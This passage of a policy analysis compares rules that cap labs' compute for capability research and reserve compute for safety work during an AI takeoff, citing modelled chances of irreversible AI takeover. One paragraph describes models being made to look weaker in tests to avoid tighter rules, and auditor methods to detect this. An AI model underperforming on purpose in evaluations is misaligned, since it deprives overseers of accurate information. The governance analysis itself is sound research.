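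Both arguments are sound but limited, and they differ mainly on whether stockpiled methods or chips are more dangerous. Methods are easier to steal than chips, which supports Lifland's argument. But the chips serving customers are already installed, and a lab could switch many of them back to research faster than it could invent new methods. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* leaves open how quickly a lab that had paused its larger training runs would catch up after resuming. Under either kind of rule, a regulator could reduce the danger by raising the limit in steps, but the rule would have to last until the final step. If an agreement collapsed earlier, labs could use everything they had stockpiled at once. The AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement includes "mutually assured compute destruction" to address this problem.

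Better software could also weaken a limit while it is still in force. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that once AI can do all AI research, software progress could plausibly keep accelerating even if the amount of hardware stayed fixed. Experiments and training runs have become more efficient, so researchers can do more of them with the same chips. If a lab under a 15% limit learned to run its experiments with half the compute, it could do as much research as a 30% limit would have allowed before.

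The AI Futures Project proposes measuring what the models can do and tightening the rules on computing shares when the models improve too fast. Labs would then have a reason to make their models look weaker in tests. The project thinks auditors could detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks and having AI auditors search the lab's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. Nobody has tried these methods on a lab under a binding limit.

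### Rules that switch on when risk rises

Lifland distinguishes between unconditional and conditional pacing. An unconditional rule, such as a 10% limit on AI research compute, applies throughout the takeoff. A conditional rule applies only after a warning sign, so one lab might have to slow down in a week when another does not.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes in a 2026 report on automated AI research that experts identify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a lab crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff away from that research. The lab could use them instead to serve customers, build new applications, make further automation safer, or work on society's defences, such as biosecurity.

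IFP wants to avoid burdening labs over dangers that may never arrive. It finds good evidence that AI is taking over more AI research, but much less evidence on how far this will speed up progress or what harm it will do. An agreed threshold could also appeal to people who disagree about the danger, because a sceptic who expects no lab to cross it loses nothing by accepting it. IFP adds that progress under its scheme might still be much faster than it is today.

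The weak point is the trigger, because confirming that a lab has reached it could take too long. IFP itself asks how long policymakers would have to react if capabilities keep growing exponentially. METR needed eleven weeks to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and a lab whose compute grows fourfold a year would add about a third in that time. A threshold that requires a similar investigation would have to be set well below the level anyone considers dangerous. Compute figures could provide an earlier warning, for instance if AI agents' share of research compute suddenly doubled.

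The AI Futures Project's preferred rule is also conditional. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would set a monthly maximum for that risk. In the project's example, a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover, and good regulation reduces that to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, the risk limit would average roughly 1% per company per month. The project calls this "enormously high" and compares it with the one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour that US aviation rules allow.

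A lab could stay under a risk limit by taking safety measures that a compute limit ignores, such as using a less efficient but safer training method or withdrawing a model that had misbehaved. But nobody can measure the risk directly, so companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares are cruder but much harder to abuse, because the same percentage applies to everyone and an auditor can check it against records. For the next year or two, that seems to outweigh the theoretical advantages of a risk limit.

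### Who should give up the chips?

Gan models the advantages and disadvantages of taking safety compute from customers or from capability research. His model follows a single lab through an eighteen-month takeoff, which starts when AI can fully automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. The lab begins with the 50/5/45 split, and its compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the lab has a 75% chance of catastrophe, which Gan defines as a permanent loss of human control over AI.

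Some of the danger builds up every month, because a powerful model has repeated chances to cause harm, and the rest comes with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Knowledge from safety research reduces all later danger by the same proportion. Gan assumes that half of this learning happens without dedicated compute, for example by studying models already in use. The other half rises with the square root of safety's share of compute.

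A regulator in the model chooses the split that minimises the danger without delaying any level of capability by more than twelve months or reducing the services customers receive during the takeoff by more than 11.5%. If all the extra safety compute comes from customers, safety's share can rise from 5% to 14.8%, while customers' share falls from 45% to 35.2%. Customers lose 22% of their chips but only 11.5% of the value, because Gan assumes that the last chips are worth less to them than the first.

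Nearly tripling safety's share of compute makes safety learning only 36% faster, but it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. The chance falls to 51% if the lab does more of the safety research early, with the same total loss to customers. Safety research then gets more than a third of all compute at the start and is back to 5% by the time capability has covered half the distance. Learning early helps because more of the danger is still ahead. Customers also lose less when chips are diverted early, because the fleet is still small and the models are weaker.

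Capability research keeps its 50% in both cases, so nothing is delayed. Each percentage point taken from capability research instead would delay the end of the takeoff by about three days. The delay would give safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, and a chip taken from research would reduce the danger 25% more than a chip taken from customers. But customers would wait longer for better models, and for the chips that capability research no longer needs after the takeoff.

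The comparison therefore depends on how many of those chips can serve customers. If all of them can, a long wait is expensive, and it is cheaper to take safety compute from customers. If none of them can, perhaps because the lab built them for training, the wait costs less and the safety compute should come from capability research.

### Which assumptions reverse the answer?

The drop from 75% to 51% follows from the model's inputs and isn't a forecast. Gan took the 75% from the AI Futures Project's example, along with its judgement that good regulation could reduce the figure to 40%. He treated that regulation as a twelve-month pause and calculated how productive safety research must be for the pause to have that effect. The result therefore depends on the assumption that more time for safety research greatly reduces the danger. If the same pause reduced the danger only to 50%, the best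 early spending plan would leave a 58% chance of catastrophe instead of 51%.

The starting risk affects the result even more. Gan also runs the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which early spending reduces to 14%. Starting from 5%, the chance falls to 2.6%. All these cases assume that the danger ends with the takeoff, for instance because a very capable AI still under human control helps make its successors safe. In one test where the danger continues afterwards, a fixed safety share paid for by customers leaves the chance of catastrophe at 99%.

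The choice between customers and research doesn't depend on the starting risk, but it does depend on several other assumptions. The table shows which changes would make capability research the better source of chips if all the freed chips could otherwise serve customers. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Assumption | Gan's baseline | Capability research should pay if the value is |
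|---|---|---|
| Capability research's share of compute | 50% | Above 64% |
| Exponent linking research pace to compute | 0.5 | Below 0.31 |
| Share of compute that can serve customers after the takeoff | 95% | Below 63.5% |
| Services that customers may lose | 11.5% | Above about 30% |
| Share of safety learning that needs no dedicated compute | 50% | 90% |
| How the value of services rises with customers' compute | Square root | Fourth root |

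Other changes favour taking the chips from customers even when none of the freed chips could serve them later: capability research using less than 42% of compute, an exponent above 0.85, or safety research being only a tenth as productive as Gan assumes. In the last case, slowing down mostly means spending more months with a dangerous model while learning little.

The research share is the easiest of these to compare with real labs. Gan applies his 64% threshold to Anthropic, where at least 73% of compute spending in early 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. He concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research and not from customers, whose usage the company already rations. The 73% includes free users and internal work, so capability research may still be below 64%. OpenAI's research share for 2025 was between half and two thirds, so it could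 be above or below the threshold.

The value of customers' compute is harder to estimate. Gan cites estimates that demand for AI output grows only slightly faster than its price falls. In his model, this means the value of an extra chip to customers drops quickly as they get more, which strongly favours letting customers keep their chips and slowing research instead. But the estimates cover short periods, and people may find many more uses for cheap AI over several years.

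At the baseline, letting the regulator cut research as well as set a safety minimum lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one percentage point if the lab uses its safety compute at the best times. The gain is much larger at a lab that devotes 65% of its compute to research. If the chips freed from research there could not serve customers, cutting research would lower the chance by another 8.5 points. A regulator planning only a small increase in safety compute could therefore reasonably worry more about when the lab uses it than about whether it comes out of research.

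Gan's case for acting early conflicts with ptd's minimum, which rises as models become more capable. It also conflicts with the AI Futures Project's wish to slow down late, because Gan's larger research cuts come mostly at the start of the takeoff. The disagreement depends on whether better AI makes safety research more productive. Gan's baseline assumes that a month of safety work yields the same knowledge at every stage. For safety's share to rise relative to customers' share, the productivity of safety research would have to grow more than threefold over the takeoff, and even that might not be enough. If AI agents do most safety research by the end, a tenfold increase is quite possible. Nobody knows how much productivity will grow, so a sensible plan would start early but save some compute for stronger models, which might use it better.

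A regulator wouldn't have to settle every uncertainty before choosing what share of compute should go to safety. Gan finds that, at the baseline budget, a rule chosen in advance adds at most 0.15 percentage points of risk compared with the best choice for someone who knew exactly how safety research worked. The increase can be nearly six points if safety work also advances capabilities. An auditor who could identify such work would therefore be more useful than a better estimate of how productive safety research is.

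### Would rivals go along?

Gan's model includes only one lab and represents its competitors with a twelve-month deadline. Real labs would have to decide how to respond to each other. If one lab adopted the 15% limit alone and finished its takeoff nine months late, as in the earlier example, a rival six months behind would overtake it. The limit would then have delayed the frontier by only six months and put the less cautious lab in the lead.

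In September 2026, Amodei called for labs to slow down together. He argued in his essay that investing in safety was no longer enough, and that labs had to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of A.I. models". Isaac (2026) reports in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that he also called for independent auditors and global cooperation on rules. He expected progress to remain fast, and wanted labs to use the time they gained wisely. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that he warned swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months.

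Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all said they agreed on the need for a slower pace. Agreeing in public is easy, however, and none of them could check whether the others had slowed down. Anthropic has linked future changes in its own compute figures to coordination among the labs, rather than offering to act first.

This position is reasonable for a large, lasting cut in research, but it is a weaker excuse for doing nothing. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August without waiting for other labs. Gan reports that Anthropic, in its registration statement, says it has delayed releases and restricted access to new models so that its safety measures could keep up. A lab could also raise safety research from 4% of its compute to 8% without losing much ground to competitors, particularly if it used newly delivered chips. Any lab could publish audited figures before it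 slowed down. Dean and Larsen hope this would start a "race to the top", in which each lab could make a small cut, prove it and wait for the others to match it.

The labs' joint promises so far don't cover compute. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. Gan points out that the commitment sets no amount of compute for safety research and doesn't specify whether any should come from compute used for customers or capability research.

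A law could solve the problem among American labs by binding them all at once. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order a simple pause with very little preparation, for example by requiring labs to use all their compute to serve customers. The law would not bind Chinese labs, however. The project puts the American lead at four to eight months in raw capability, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped, because Chinese labs learn so much from American models and methods and would have less to copy.

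If those estimates are right, the delay of roughly one year that Dean and Larsen expect from their 15% limit would use up almost all of the United States' lead. The AI Futures Project would let American labs speed up again if China were about to overtake them. It also argues that poor security makes the present lead less valuable than it looks, since China could steal a powerful model soon after an American lab trained it. A year spent protecting models from theft might therefore leave the United States further ahead at the stage that matters most. An agreement that included China could allow a delay of years or even decades, in the project's view, but it would take longer to negotiate and need much stronger verification than an audit of company records.
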